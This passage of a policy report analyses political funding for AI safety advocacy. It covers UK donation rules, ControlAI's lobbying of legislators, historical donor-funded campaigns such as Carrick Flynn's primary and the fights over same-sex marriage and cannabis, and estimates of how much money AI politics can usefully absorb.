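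People and organisations without a UK base or a place on the electoral register may spend only £700 on regulated campaigning. Americans also can't give a British party more than £500. But a British citizen who works for an AI company in San Francisco can register to vote from abroad and then donate, and until 2026 they could give any amount.

In March 2026 the UK government announced a cap of £100,000 a year on donations from voters who live abroad and a moratorium on cryptocurrency donations, according to its *Cap on donations from overseas electors and ban on crypto donations*. The Rycroft Review, an official inquiry into foreign interference, had recommended both. The cap needed an act of Parliament but would be backdated to the announcement. According to MHCLG's *Protecting UK democracy from hostile actors and foreign interference* (2026), ministers planned in September to keep donors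 who move or return to Britain under the cap until they had lived there for a full calendar year, so an employee couldn't avoid it by flying home shortly before an election.

Other proposals would affect AI safety groups more directly. JBizNews' *Overseas political funding capped and crypto donations blocked* reports that the government plans to require non-party campaigners to declare donations all year and take money only from donors who can legally give to UK parties. PoliticsHome's *Government announces overseas donation cap and cryptocurrency donation ban* reports that ministers were also considering a ban on foreign-funded political advertising and a register of lobbyists who work for overseas interests. If ministers define these terms broadly, a British group with American donors could lose part of its funding or have to register as a foreign lobbyist.

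### ControlAI's campaign in Westminster

ControlAI, the group behind the videos with online creators, wants governments to ban superintelligence. In December 2024 it began writing to British parliamentarians it had never met. Its staff brief each one on the risk of extinction, ask them to sign a public statement, and then encourage those who sign to speak in public and act in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports 125 signatures from more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. Its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Just under half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

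The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts it at or near the top for speed. The closest match is Zero Hour, which won the support of 246 MPs and peers for a climate bill in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gathered 125 signatures in 16 months, or 94 a year, but the rate falls to 70 a year without the 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's request was also easier to accept in one respect. Zero Hour wanted support for a particular bill, while ControlAI asked legislators to sign a statement that calls on the government to keep its own promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and doesn't mention a ban.

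About three people did this work. If each cost £100,000 a year, including overheads, the campaign cost £400,000 over the 16 months, or £3,200 per signature. Counting all of ControlAI's staff, up to 15 people in several countries, would raise the cost to about £16,000 per signature. Either figure is small compared with what American donors spend on a single congressional race.

ControlAI has collected signatures but has so far made little progress towards a law. Friends of the Earth, another of the eight, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion supporting a climate law, and the Climate Change Act passed within three and a half years. ControlAI's work has led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an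 emergency, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Signing the letter was a much stronger commitment than signing the campaign's original statement. But Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government rejected the bill, and a backbench MP's bill rarely becomes law without government support.

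In October ministers still disagreed about how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI. He promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and to seek an agreement under which developers would report incidents and let independent experts check their work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

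The letter had asked for something similar at the G20, so the campaign may have contributed, but Burnham gave other reasons. The government's AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an attack on the benefits department had probably involved AI tools. He didn't propose a ban or the emergency shutdown power. ControlAI helped make superintelligence a respectable subject in Parliament, but there is no good evidence yet that it changed government policy.

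ControlAI's main weakness may be that it mostly talks to people without executive power. The assessment counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. The department responsible for AI held nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else.

### One employee in Ottawa

ControlAI's results in Canada suggest that its method doesn't depend on British politics. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who all work for ControlAI, report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and that this led to several parliamentary hearings on AI risk. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, Canadian MPs and senators from several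 parties have since signed a statement calling for an international ban on superintelligence. The statement goes further than the British one and cost little more than one salary, but Canada hasn't passed a law as a result either.

### Whether to go abroad, and with how much

The best argument for spending in these capitals is that access is cheap and rules can spread. A company that has written a safety framework for the EU can use most of it to comply with a similar law elsewhere, which weakens its case against that law. California's SB 53 is weak evidence that US states copy EU rules. It was signed less than three months after the EU published its code of practice and covers some of the same subjects, but California's own expert report probably influenced it more than the EU code did.

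Few of the leading AI companies are in Europe. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Mistral is in Paris, but the US government has far more power than European governments over OpenAI, Anthropic and the rest of Google. If Britain banned superintelligence within its borders, it could still face the same danger from a laboratory in California. The case for spending in London therefore rests mostly on diplomacy, and Britain's G20 presidency makes 2027 an unusually good year to test it. The case for Brussels is stronger, because the AI Act already binds American companies that want customers in the EU.

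Advocacy in these capitals could use only small amounts of money by the new donors' standards. The table assumes that each advocate costs £100,000 ($130,000) a year.

| Where | What the money would buy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | Ten teams the size of the Future of Life Institute's in 2024 | $5 million |
| London | Five groups of ten advocates, each about three times ControlAI's UK team | $6.5 million |
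| Ottawa, Paris, Berlin, Rome and Tokyo | Ten advocates in each | $6.5 million |
| Most other G20 capitals | One or two advocates in each, on ControlAI's estimate | $5 million |
| **Total** | | **$23 million** |

The total is only a little more than pro-safety groups spent on Alex Bores's primary. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and advertising would add to it. Miotti and colleagues say ControlAI could use $500 million a year, but it would spend much of that on reaching the American public. They put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million, and say these estimates are mostly gut feeling.

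Hiring may hold the work back more than money does. The plans in the table would require well over 100 people who know both AI and the politics of a particular country, and ControlAI has fewer than 15 staff. American donors would also benefit from finding local co-funders first, because a British or European group funded entirely from California is easy to portray as a foreign lobby.

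## How earlier single-issue campaigns paid for by rich donors turned out

The closest precedent for AI safety donors is Protect Our Future, a super PAC that spent more than $20 million on the 2022 Democratic primaries to elect advocates of pandemic prevention. Its main funder and the candidate it backed most heavily both came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The same movement supplied much of AI safety's early money. Older campaigns on guns, climate, same-sex marriage and cannabis lasted longer, and some won.

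### Pandemic prevention and the Flynn primary

In the summer of 2021, Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his brother Gabe lobbied Congress for $30 billion to prepare for future pandemics, but got nothing close to it. They then tried a California ballot initiative and a super PAC, according to a Puck article by Theodore Schleifer quoted on Election Law Blog. Sam Bankman-Fried told Schleifer that no lobby opposed pandemic preparedness and that "the default for everything is inaction," so a few members of Congress who cared about it more than anything else might achieve a lot.

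By the end of June 2022, the super PAC Protect Our Future had raised $28 million, $23 million of it from Bankman-Fried. FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022) reports that the PAC had spent $21.3 million by 21 July, all of it in Democratic primaries for the House.

About half of that went to Carrick Flynn, who was running in a new Oregon district that included Salem and some of Portland's suburbs. Flynn grew up in Oregon but spent most of his career elsewhere before moving back in 2020. He had gone to Yale Law School, helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, and lobbied Congress for the pandemic money. Bankman-Fried had never met him. The super PAC spent $10.5 million supporting Flynn and $938,600 attacking Andrea Salinas, his main rival, according to Roll Call's *Crypto-linked super PACs boost spending on primary races* (2022).

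Salinas was a state legislator who had worked for three members of Congress. *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (Stites and Brynelson, 2022) lists endorsements from a former governor, the state's largest labour group and Senator Elizabeth Warren. Bold PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, had recruited her and helped her hire staff before Bankman-Fried's money arrived.

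In April the House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leadership and normally saves its money for races against Republicans, spent about $1 million supporting Flynn. Six of his rivals objected, and Oregon's Senator Jeff Merkley called the spending "flat-out wrong", according to Willamette Week's *Candidates for Oregon's New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing* (2022). Bankman-Fried gave the House Majority PAC $6 million in the same election cycle, which made its support for Flynn easy to attack, though it doesn't prove he bought that support. Bold PAC responded by spending $1.4 million on Salinas, its largest effort for one candidate. Its chair, Ruben Gallego, told The Hill (2022) that the House Majority PAC had "overplayed their hand".

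Salinas won in May with about twice as many votes as Flynn, who came second of nine. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) calculated that Flynn's side spent $1,217 for each vote he received, against $101 for Salinas.

Despite the high cost per vote, the advertising probably helped Flynn. Hardly any voters had heard of him when he entered the race, and without the money he would probably have finished much lower. But he needed roughly twice as many votes to catch Salinas. The extra votes would have cost another $14 million at the same average price, and the price would surely have risen, because the advertisements had already saturated local television.

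According to local accounts, Flynn was as much to blame for the defeat as the money was. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he upset environmentalists by criticising efforts to protect the spotted owl. When a leaked Supreme Court draft made abortion the main subject of the race, Salinas already had an advertisement about it on air. The super PAC responded with a story about Flynn's mother, which confused people.

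*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, which a supporter posted on the Effective Altruism Forum just after the vote, mentions that Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. The supporter thought Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first. A local Democratic organiser replied that fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from Oregonians. The organiser thought Flynn's out-of-state donors would have done more for pandemic preparedness by raising the subject with Salinas.

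Those donors had given Flynn an estimated $900,000 directly, on top of the super PAC's spending. Some had argued that the race must be close because a betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each. The supporter pointed out that the odds could equally mean that nobody knew what would happen, in which case an extra dollar was less likely to decide the result.

Protect Our Future's other candidates did better. Lucy McBath won in Georgia after the group spent $1.9 million supporting her, Robert Garcia won in California, and Valerie Foushee won in North Carolina. In Illinois, Jonathan Jackson and Nikki Budzinski won but Gil Villegas lost, according to The Block's *Win some, lose some* (2022). The forum post attributes the difference to the other candidates all having more political experience than Flynn. That is plausible, but experienced candidates are also more likely to win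 without help, so their victories don't show that the money helped.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Federal prosecutors said that Bankman-Fried's companies had paid for political gifts with "stolen customer money", as Roll Call's *Bankman-Fried made agriculture panel members focus of campaign support* (2022) reports, and many politicians promised to give the money away. Opponents were still using the connection to Bankman-Fried against one candidate, Alex Bores, more than three years later. Protect Our Future had endorsed Bores when he first ran for the New York legislature in 2022, and Gabe Bankman-Fried had co-hosted a fundraiser for him, according to The Intercept (2022). In March 2026, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC sent voters in Bores's congressional district leaflets linking him to Bankman-Fried's associates, Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *The Industry That Shared SBF's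 Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*.

### The pandemic initiative in California

The California initiative would have added 0.75% to the tax on incomes above $5 million for ten years, raising between $500 million and $1.5 billion a year. Half would have gone to a new institute for preventing pandemics. Supporters raised more than $21 million in under six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's the fate of California's pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). Bankman-Fried's hedge fund supplied $12 million through a nonprofit run by his brother. Nearly all the rest came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which lists a grant of $11.1 million over two years.

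The campaign collected more than a million signatures, enough to qualify for the ballot. But Governor Newsom never supported the measure, and inflation had made any tax rise unpopular, so its backers decided not to put it to voters in 2022 (Los Angeles Times, *California's public health tax is dead for the year*, 2022). By November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, the campaign had $78.56 left.

In June 2024 the backers withdrew the measure in return for a bill that moved a state medical research programme into the health agency and required the programme to cover pandemic prevention as well. The announcement from Governor Gavin Newsom's office, *California to focus on pandemic preparedness and prevention through precision medicine research* (2024), doesn't mention a new tax or fund. Legislators had little reason to offer more, because the supporters clearly couldn't afford a campaign.

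### Bloomberg and gun control

Michael Bloomberg has paid for gun control campaigns since 2006, when he was mayor of New York and co-founded Mayors Against Illegal Guns. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, the group spent about $12 million on advertisements urging senators to require background checks for more gun sales. The bill got 54 votes in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed. One target, Senator Mark Pryor of Arkansas, responded with his own advertisement, saying that nobody from New York or Washington told him what to do.

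Bloomberg had given $350,000 to defend two Colorado state senators who had supported new gun laws. Voters recalled both that September, but the laws stayed in place.

In 2014 Bloomberg pledged $50 million to a new organisation, Everytown for Gun Safety, which combined the mayors' group with Moms Demand Action, a volunteer network formed after Sandy Hook. Everytown put more effort into the states. That year it helped pass a background check initiative in Washington state, where rich local residents supplied much of the money. In 2016 it paid for most of two similar campaigns, and won narrowly in Nevada but lost in Maine. Nevada's new law went unenforced because it relied on the FBI to carry out checks and the FBI refused. In 2019 a Democratic legislature passed a version that worked.

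The biggest change came in Virginia, where Everytown spent about $2.5 million on the 2019 elections. Democrats won both houses of the legislature and the next year passed a background check law and several other gun laws. Everytown and its volunteers claimed much of the credit, but Virginia had been moving towards the Democrats for a decade, and the party might have won anyway.

Political scientists give some reason to think the organisation mattered. In *Disarmed* (2006), Kristin Goss argued that gun control had never become a mass movement, partly because it lacked steady patrons and had pursued national laws instead of building up from local ones. Bloomberg's later spending addressed both problems. Shootings alone don't produce gun control. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020) that a mass shooting raised the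 number of gun bills introduced in a state by 15%, but that in Republican legislatures it led to more laws loosening restrictions. When Congress finally passed a gun law in 2022, after the school shooting in Uvalde, it left out universal background checks, which Bloomberg's groups had sought for years.

### Steyer and climate change

Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, spent about $74 million on the 2014 midterms, more than any other publicly known donor. His super PAC, NextGen Climate, supported Democrats in seven races for governor or the Senate and won three. Of those three, only the New Hampshire Senate race was close. Republicans took control of the Senate.

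NextGen had hoped other donors would contribute $50 million but raised only a small part of that. Some of its advertisements weren't about climate. In Iowa, for example, it attacked the Republican candidate over jobs moving overseas. Its strategist, Chris Lehane, who later ran global affairs at OpenAI, said after the election that the campaign had made Republicans uncomfortable about denying climate change and had built an organisation for 2016. But climate remained a low priority for most voters, and the next president withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

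The four defeats don't prove the money was useless, because it was a bad year for Democrats. Steyer's ballot measures are a better comparison because the donor and the cause were the same. In 2012 he gave about $30 million to a California initiative that closed a corporate tax loophole and spent part of the proceeds on energy efficiency. Opponents hardly campaigned, and the initiative passed with about 60% of the vote.

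In 2018 Tom Steyer funded nearly identical ballot measures in Nevada and Arizona requiring each state to get half its electricity from renewable sources by 2030. Nevada's main utility stayed neutral, and 59% of voters said yes. Arizona's largest utility paid for a campaign that outspent Steyer's, and 69% said no. The states differ in other ways, but the gap between the results is far too large to be explained by party loyalty, and Steyer's clear demand won only in the state where no rich company fought it.

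### Marriage equality

In 2004, voters in 13 states approved constitutional bans on same-sex marriage. That year 11 funders formed the Civil Marriage Collaborative to campaign for marriage rights state by state. It eventually had 14 members, which invested more than $153 million, including over $20 million in a shared fund, according to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The fund gave about $2 million a year in grants to 501(c)(3) organisations, so most of the money paid for public education rather than lobbying.

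Other donors paid for political campaigns for same-sex marriage. Tim Gill, a software entrepreneur from Colorado, organised donations to state legislative races, often without publicising their source. After New York's Senate rejected a same-sex marriage bill by 38 votes to 24 in 2009, a group connected to Gill spent about $800,000 and helped remove three senators who had voted no. In 2011, Paul Singer and other Republican hedge fund managers helped pay for another lobbying campaign, and a new bill passed by 33 votes to 29 with the support of four Republicans. All four had left the Senate by 2015, some after losing to opponents who attacked them for their votes.

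The campaign for same-sex marriage lost almost every popular vote until 2012. Its most expensive defeat was in California in 2008, when the two sides raised over $80 million and 52% of voters approved a ban. Campaigners then tested their messages and found that talking about love and commitment persuaded more people than talking about rights and benefits. They won all four state votes in 2012. By the time the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, 37 states already allowed it, mostly because of court rulings.

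Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement* calls the collaborative one of the key funders behind the shift in public opinion from majority opposition in 2001 to 57% support in 2015. Both Candid and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors write for philanthropists, which gives them a reason to present philanthropy as effective. Support rose nationwide, including in states where the funders spent little. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America* (2012) that most of the increase up to 2010 came from people changing their minds rather than from older generations dying. Campaigns may have contributed to that, but so did friends and relatives coming out.

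The evidence that money mattered is stronger for specific events. The lawsuits, the effort to unseat the New York senators, and the tests that changed the message all needed funding. Even if opinion was going to shift anyway, this spending probably changed the law several years sooner.

### Cannabis legalisation

In 1996 George Soros, the insurance executive Peter Lewis and a few other rich donors rescued a struggling petition to legalise medical cannabis in California by paying professional signature collectors. The measure passed with 56% of the vote. The donors then funded similar measures in other western states and in Maine. Lewis alone spent at least $40 million on the cause before he died in 2013, according to press estimates.

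Full legalisation of cannabis took longer. California voters rejected it in 2010, but Colorado and Washington approved it in 2012. Washington's campaign, led by a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to reassure undecided voters by including a heavy tax and a limit for drivers similar to the one for alcohol. Its opponents raised almost no money. By the end of 2024, 24 states had legalised recreational cannabis, 15 of them through ballot measures, although it was still illegal under federal law.

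Some well-funded campaigns to legalise cannabis failed. In Ohio in 2015, investors spent over $20 million on an initiative that would have reserved commercial growing for ten sites they controlled, and 64% of voters rejected it. Eight years later, Ohioans approved legalisation without that clause. In Florida in 2024, the cannabis company Trulieve gave more than $140 million to a measure that got 56% of the vote, short of the 60% the state requires.

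National support for cannabis legalisation rose from 25% in the mid-1990s to over 60% by 2017, so later campaigns had a much easier task. Jacob Felson, Amy Adamczyk and Christopher Thomas think the most likely cause is that the news media began to treat cannabis as a medical subject (*How and Why Have Attitudes about Cannabis Legalization Changed so Much?*, 2019). If they are right, the early donors may have helped change opinion indirectly, because the medical initiatives gave journalists something to report.

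### What the successful campaigns had in common

| Campaign | Main period | Some of the money | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 2004–2015 | $153 million from 14 institutions | Let same-sex couples marry | Legal nationwide |
| Cannabis | 1996 onwards | At least $40 million from Lewis | Legal medical, then recreational use | Recreational use legal in 24 states by 2024 |
| Guns | 2006 onwards | $50 million pledged to Everytown in 2014 | Background checks on all sales | Several state laws; a limited federal law |
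| Climate | 2014 | $74 million from Steyer | Elect supporters of climate action | Three wins in seven races |
| Pandemics | 2021–2022 | About $50 million for the super PAC and initiative | Elect champions; tax high incomes | Flynn lost; initiative withdrawn |

Donors to the marriage and cannabis campaigns kept giving after defeats that would have ended a two-year campaign. Their persistence may be partly a result of success, since donors are more willing to continue when polls are improving. But marriage campaigners lost the California vote in 2008 and used what they learned from it four years later. Flynn's supporters also learned a good deal from his defeat, but their main funder was gone within six months of it.

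Working with established groups also seems to help. Everytown took over an existing volunteer network, and a well-known civil liberties group ran Washington's cannabis campaign. In Oregon, the experienced organisations backed Salinas. Local voters accept outside money more easily when it supports someone they already trust, which may be why $1.9 million for McBath caused less trouble than $10.5 million for Flynn.

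A specific demand lets donors see whether they have won. With same-sex marriage, donors could check whether couples in a state were allowed to marry, and voters could understand the question without trusting anyone's technical judgement. Steyer's candidates could offer only a general commitment to act on climate, while his ballot measures named a tax loophole to close or a percentage of electricity to get from renewable sources. A clear demand still needs careful drafting, as Nevada's unenforced gun law shows.

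The donor's visibility mattered most when the donor was easier to attack than the policy. Pryor could campaign against Bloomberg instead of discussing background checks, and Ohio voters who supported legal cannabis could still vote against a monopoly. Gill avoided this problem by keeping quiet, though people who object to dark money will object to that too. Virginia still passed its gun laws despite Bloomberg's fame.

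These five campaigns are a poor guide to how often such efforts succeed, because people mostly remember the dramatic victories and the expensive failures. Few remember Mayday PAC, which law professor Lawrence Lessig founded in 2014 to reduce the influence of money in politics. It spent about $10 million on a popular cause, but only two of the eight candidates it supported won, both in safe seats. FWD.us, which Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives launched in 2013 to achieve broad immigration reform, still hasn't won it. The marriage and cannabis donors also benefited from favourable trends in public opinion, which a donor choosing a cause today can't count on.

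### How AI safety compares

AI safety has some of the features that helped earlier campaigns. Polls show large majorities for safeguards, states can act before Congress does, and its donors have enough money to continue for decades. The Hugging Face breach gave campaigners a real event to describe, as Sandy Hook did for gun control. Bores and Scott Wiener also had more local support than Flynn, since they were established legislators before AI donors backed them.

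The opponents of AI safety campaigns look more like Arizona's utility than like the opponents of same-sex marriage, most of whom had no profits at stake. Congress can also override state AI laws, whereas the federal government mostly left state cannabis laws alone. Many AI safety donors think they have only a few years, but the marriage funders needed 11, and they started long after the first lawsuits.

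The most important difference is that AI safety advocates have no single agreed demand. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, while the main state laws require companies to publish safety plans. Others want licensing, outside audits or limits on chip exports, and the donors disagree about whether companies should release their strongest models. Marriage campaigners argued too, especially about whether to accept civil unions, but they knew what complete success would be.

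Outside audits are probably the closest thing to a shared demand, since Illinois has passed a law requiring them and the Trahan-Obernolte draft included them. They would be easier to explain to voters than most AI policies. But some campaigners would see an audit requirement as a first step and others as a distraction from a ban, and nobody can yet be sure an auditor would recognise a dangerous model.

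## How much money AI politics can use before returns fall

Companies spend far less on politics than they would if political money worked as well as many people suppose. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) proposed an answer. One of the paper's examples is the sugar subsidy, which the House voted 267 to 146 to keep in 1985. By one estimate, the subsidy would have lost by seven votes without the industry's $192,000 in campaign contributions. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years, so each dollar contributed would have earned about $26,000.

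If companies expected such returns, they would give as much as the law allowed, but few did. Around 2000, 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no political action committee (PAC) to collect donations from their managers. Only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates were at or near the legal maximum.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that campaign contributions have very little effect on how members of Congress vote. They reviewed nearly 40 studies, and in three out of four tests contributions had no significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. They also analysed House members' voting records from 1978 to 1994, as rated by the US Chamber of Commerce on a scale from 0 to 100. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's rating by two points at most, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the rating by more than 30. When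 they compared each member only with that member's own record in other years, the effect of the money disappeared.

In their view, most donors give for much the same reasons that people give to public radio, not as an investment. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 in the 2000 elections. Candidates who need more money can raise it from people like these, so no industry has much leverage over them. Ansolabehere later added, according to Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (2013), that some companies spend heavily and get nothing while others spend little and gain a great deal. The sugar producers may have been lucky.

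The puzzle concerns private profit, and a donor who values everyone's safety might accept a much lower chance of success than a sugar producer would. But both need their money to change what legislators do, and companies with billions at stake have mostly judged that more money would change little. The evidence is less informative about very large gifts, because it predates the super PACs that emerged in 2010 and the law capped a PAC's gifts at $10,000 per candidate.

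### Other answers to the puzzle

In *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests instead that free riding keeps political spending low. He estimated that Americans spent about $9 billion on the 2018 elections, lobbying and think tanks, less than the almond industry earns in a year. A company that pays to change a law also helps competitors who paid nothing, so each waits for the others. If he is right, a few rich donors who don't mind free riders, as many AI safety donors don't, could achieve a great deal. But the sugar producers had already organised themselves and still gave only $192,000, so free riding may not be the full explanation.

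Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that much of interest groups' influence comes from threatened contributions that are never made. Suppose an industry offers a candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so in their model the $2,000 buys as much support as an ordinary gift of $12,000. The model predicts that groups with narrow interests will give mostly to candidates who are sure to win, while groups that care who wins will give in close races. They found both patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990.

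Their theory makes Leading the Future's spending on safe seats seem more reasonable. The spending may buy goodwill even though it can't change who wins, and unspent money makes a threat to fund an opponent credible.

The cryptocurrency industry tried threats on a much larger scale in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, raised $260 million, three times as much as the pro-Israel group AIPAC, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*. Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who was running for the Senate in California. She came third in the primary, and two months later the House passed a bill the industry wanted. Porter might have lost anyway, but other politicians took the warning seriously. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians risked little by agreeing with the industry.

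A government's own priorities may also keep spending low. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which a government makes deals with groups whose laws would do little harm, so that it can concentrate on defeating more harmful ones. In the model, a small gift is enough to win a law the government doesn't much mind, but even a large gift fails if the government strongly objects. This fits Baumgartner and his colleagues' finding that the administration's position mattered more than money.

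Two studies cast doubt on large hidden returns. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch) found that companies don't gain on average when a candidate they funded wins. That test could miss returns from threats, because a threatened candidate and her opponent might both support the company. *Campaign Finance Regulations* is harder to dismiss. It found that regulatory decisions affecting hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate political gifts had no apparent effect on the companies' share prices. If gifts or threats had earned those companies much, investors should have reacted.

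### Why extra money achieves less

Donors can always spend more on AI politics, but they should stop well before the marginal return reaches zero, because the same money could pay for research. The tax advantage of charitable gifts is a reason to stop even sooner.

Competitive races are scarce. Ansolabehere and colleagues examined 1,735 House races from 1992 to 2000, and only 293 ended with a margin below five points. Candidates in those races already spent more than three times as much as candidates in the safest seats, so an outside group's advertisements had more to compete with.

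Advertising also gets more expensive when both sides want the same airtime in the same weeks. Federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rates shortly before an election, but super PACs pay the market price. A race costs far less when nobody else is fighting over it. According to the Texas Tribune, Leading the Future's Republican super PAC paid about $372,000 to air an advertisement for Chris Gober across his Texas district. The two main networks spent 57 times as much on Alex Bores's primary.

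Money can't quickly create experienced staff either. Leicht warns that pooled funds and advisory services for donors won't be enough, because hastily built coalitions break down in a prominent fight. The Center for AI Policy's director counted 56 full-time advocates in 2025. Even if that number doubled every year, there would be fewer than 450 in 2028.

Donors can hire more lobbyists, but Congress has only 535 members, and their time is limited. Voters' attention is limited too. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that safety groups were running new advertisements almost daily in late October, yet fewer than 0.5% of voters in a national poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Representative Lori Trahan points to exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice. The two findings are compatible, because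 an issue can influence people's votes without being the one they consider most important.

Lobbyists also need a bill to lobby for. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan says she is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause dangerous models. Until she and her colleagues settle on a text, lobbyists can build support for the general idea but can't count votes. Meanwhile, donors could usefully pay for legal drafting and talks with possible sponsors, but neither costs much.

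### How much each use could absorb

The table gives estimates of how much pro-safety groups in the United States could use well in a year. The ceiling is the point past which another dollar would probably achieve less than half as much as the average dollar before it. The observed figures are real, but the low and high figures are rough estimates based on guesses about how many races, states and people are worth funding.

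| Use | Observed figure | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year | Reason for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | About $84 million a year by 11 technology companies and their trade associations | $14 million (60 lobbyists) | $46 million (200 lobbyists) | Few committees handle AI, and members have little time |
| State lobbying | No comparable national total | $5 million (two lobbyists in each of 10 states) | $23 million (four in each of 25 states) | Few states are ready to pass a frontier AI law |
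| Federal races | $44.4 million by pro-safety super PACs for the 2026 elections | $15 million (30 races at $1 million) | $70 million (70 races at $2 million) | Few races are close, and the easiest votes come first |
| State races | $65 million set aside by Meta for 2026 | $5 million (100 races at $100,000) | $30 million (200 races at $200,000 and four for governor at $5 million) | Campaigns are small, and few legislators shape AI bills |
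| Initiatives | About $40 million raised for the median California initiative in 2026 | $5 million (one $10 million petition, dropped in return for a law) | $60 million (one California campaign at $80 million and two elsewhere at $20 million) | Each needs an agreed text and can attract rich opponents |
| Issue advertising | $10 million for Build American AI's campaign | $12 million (four weeks at $3 million) | $60 million (20 weeks at $3 million) | Persuasion fades within days |
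| Advocacy staff | 56 advocates in 2025 | $20 million (100 people) | $60 million (300 people) | Experienced people are scarce |
| **Total** | | **$76 million** | **$349 million** | |

The table's yearly figures for elections and initiatives are half their full cost, because they mostly come every two years. The cost of $230,000 a year per lobbyist is based on six AI and technology companies, which together paid for 324 lobbyists and spent about $18.7 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, or $75 million a year. The other advocates cost $200,000 each, including overheads. The advertising figure of $3 million a week is the cost of the heaviest advertising in the 2006 Texas experiment.

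The high estimate for state races includes governors because they have vetoed or weakened AI bills. The industry is already spending on governors' races. Leading the Future funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Even money spent within these limits may achieve little. Based on Kang's estimate for energy policies, the full $46 million for federal lobbying would change one policy's chance of becoming law by only about 18 percentage points, even if returns never fell.

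AI politics could use a large amount of money compared with what funders spend on research. The range is between half and two and a half times Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025, which came to a little over $140 million. It is 10% to 44% of Tristan Williams's estimate of $800 million for the whole AI safety field.

The totals are small, however, compared with the new fortunes. One per cent of the $28 billion in shares that Anthropic's co-founders haven't pledged would be $280 million, which would cover nearly four years at the low estimate or about ten months at the high one. Politics could use much more money than AI safety donors used to give it, but it can't use tens of billions of dollars.

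Two pro-safety groups, Public First Action and Guardrails Alliance, had together raised about $112 million by October 2026, most of it within a year. That is more than pro-safety groups can use well in a year if the low estimate is right, and a third of what they could use if the high estimate is right.

### What 2026 says about the estimates

The Leading the Future network ended the elections with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), though OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, found only about $75 million in federal filings by June. Hashim and Irwin report that the network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October.

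These figures leave a lot of money unexplained. Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, so some of the announced total may never have arrived. According to an Intercept analysis summarised by Bot Mutiny, the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog says this broke the disclosure rules. The arrangement also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much of the money was spent usefully.

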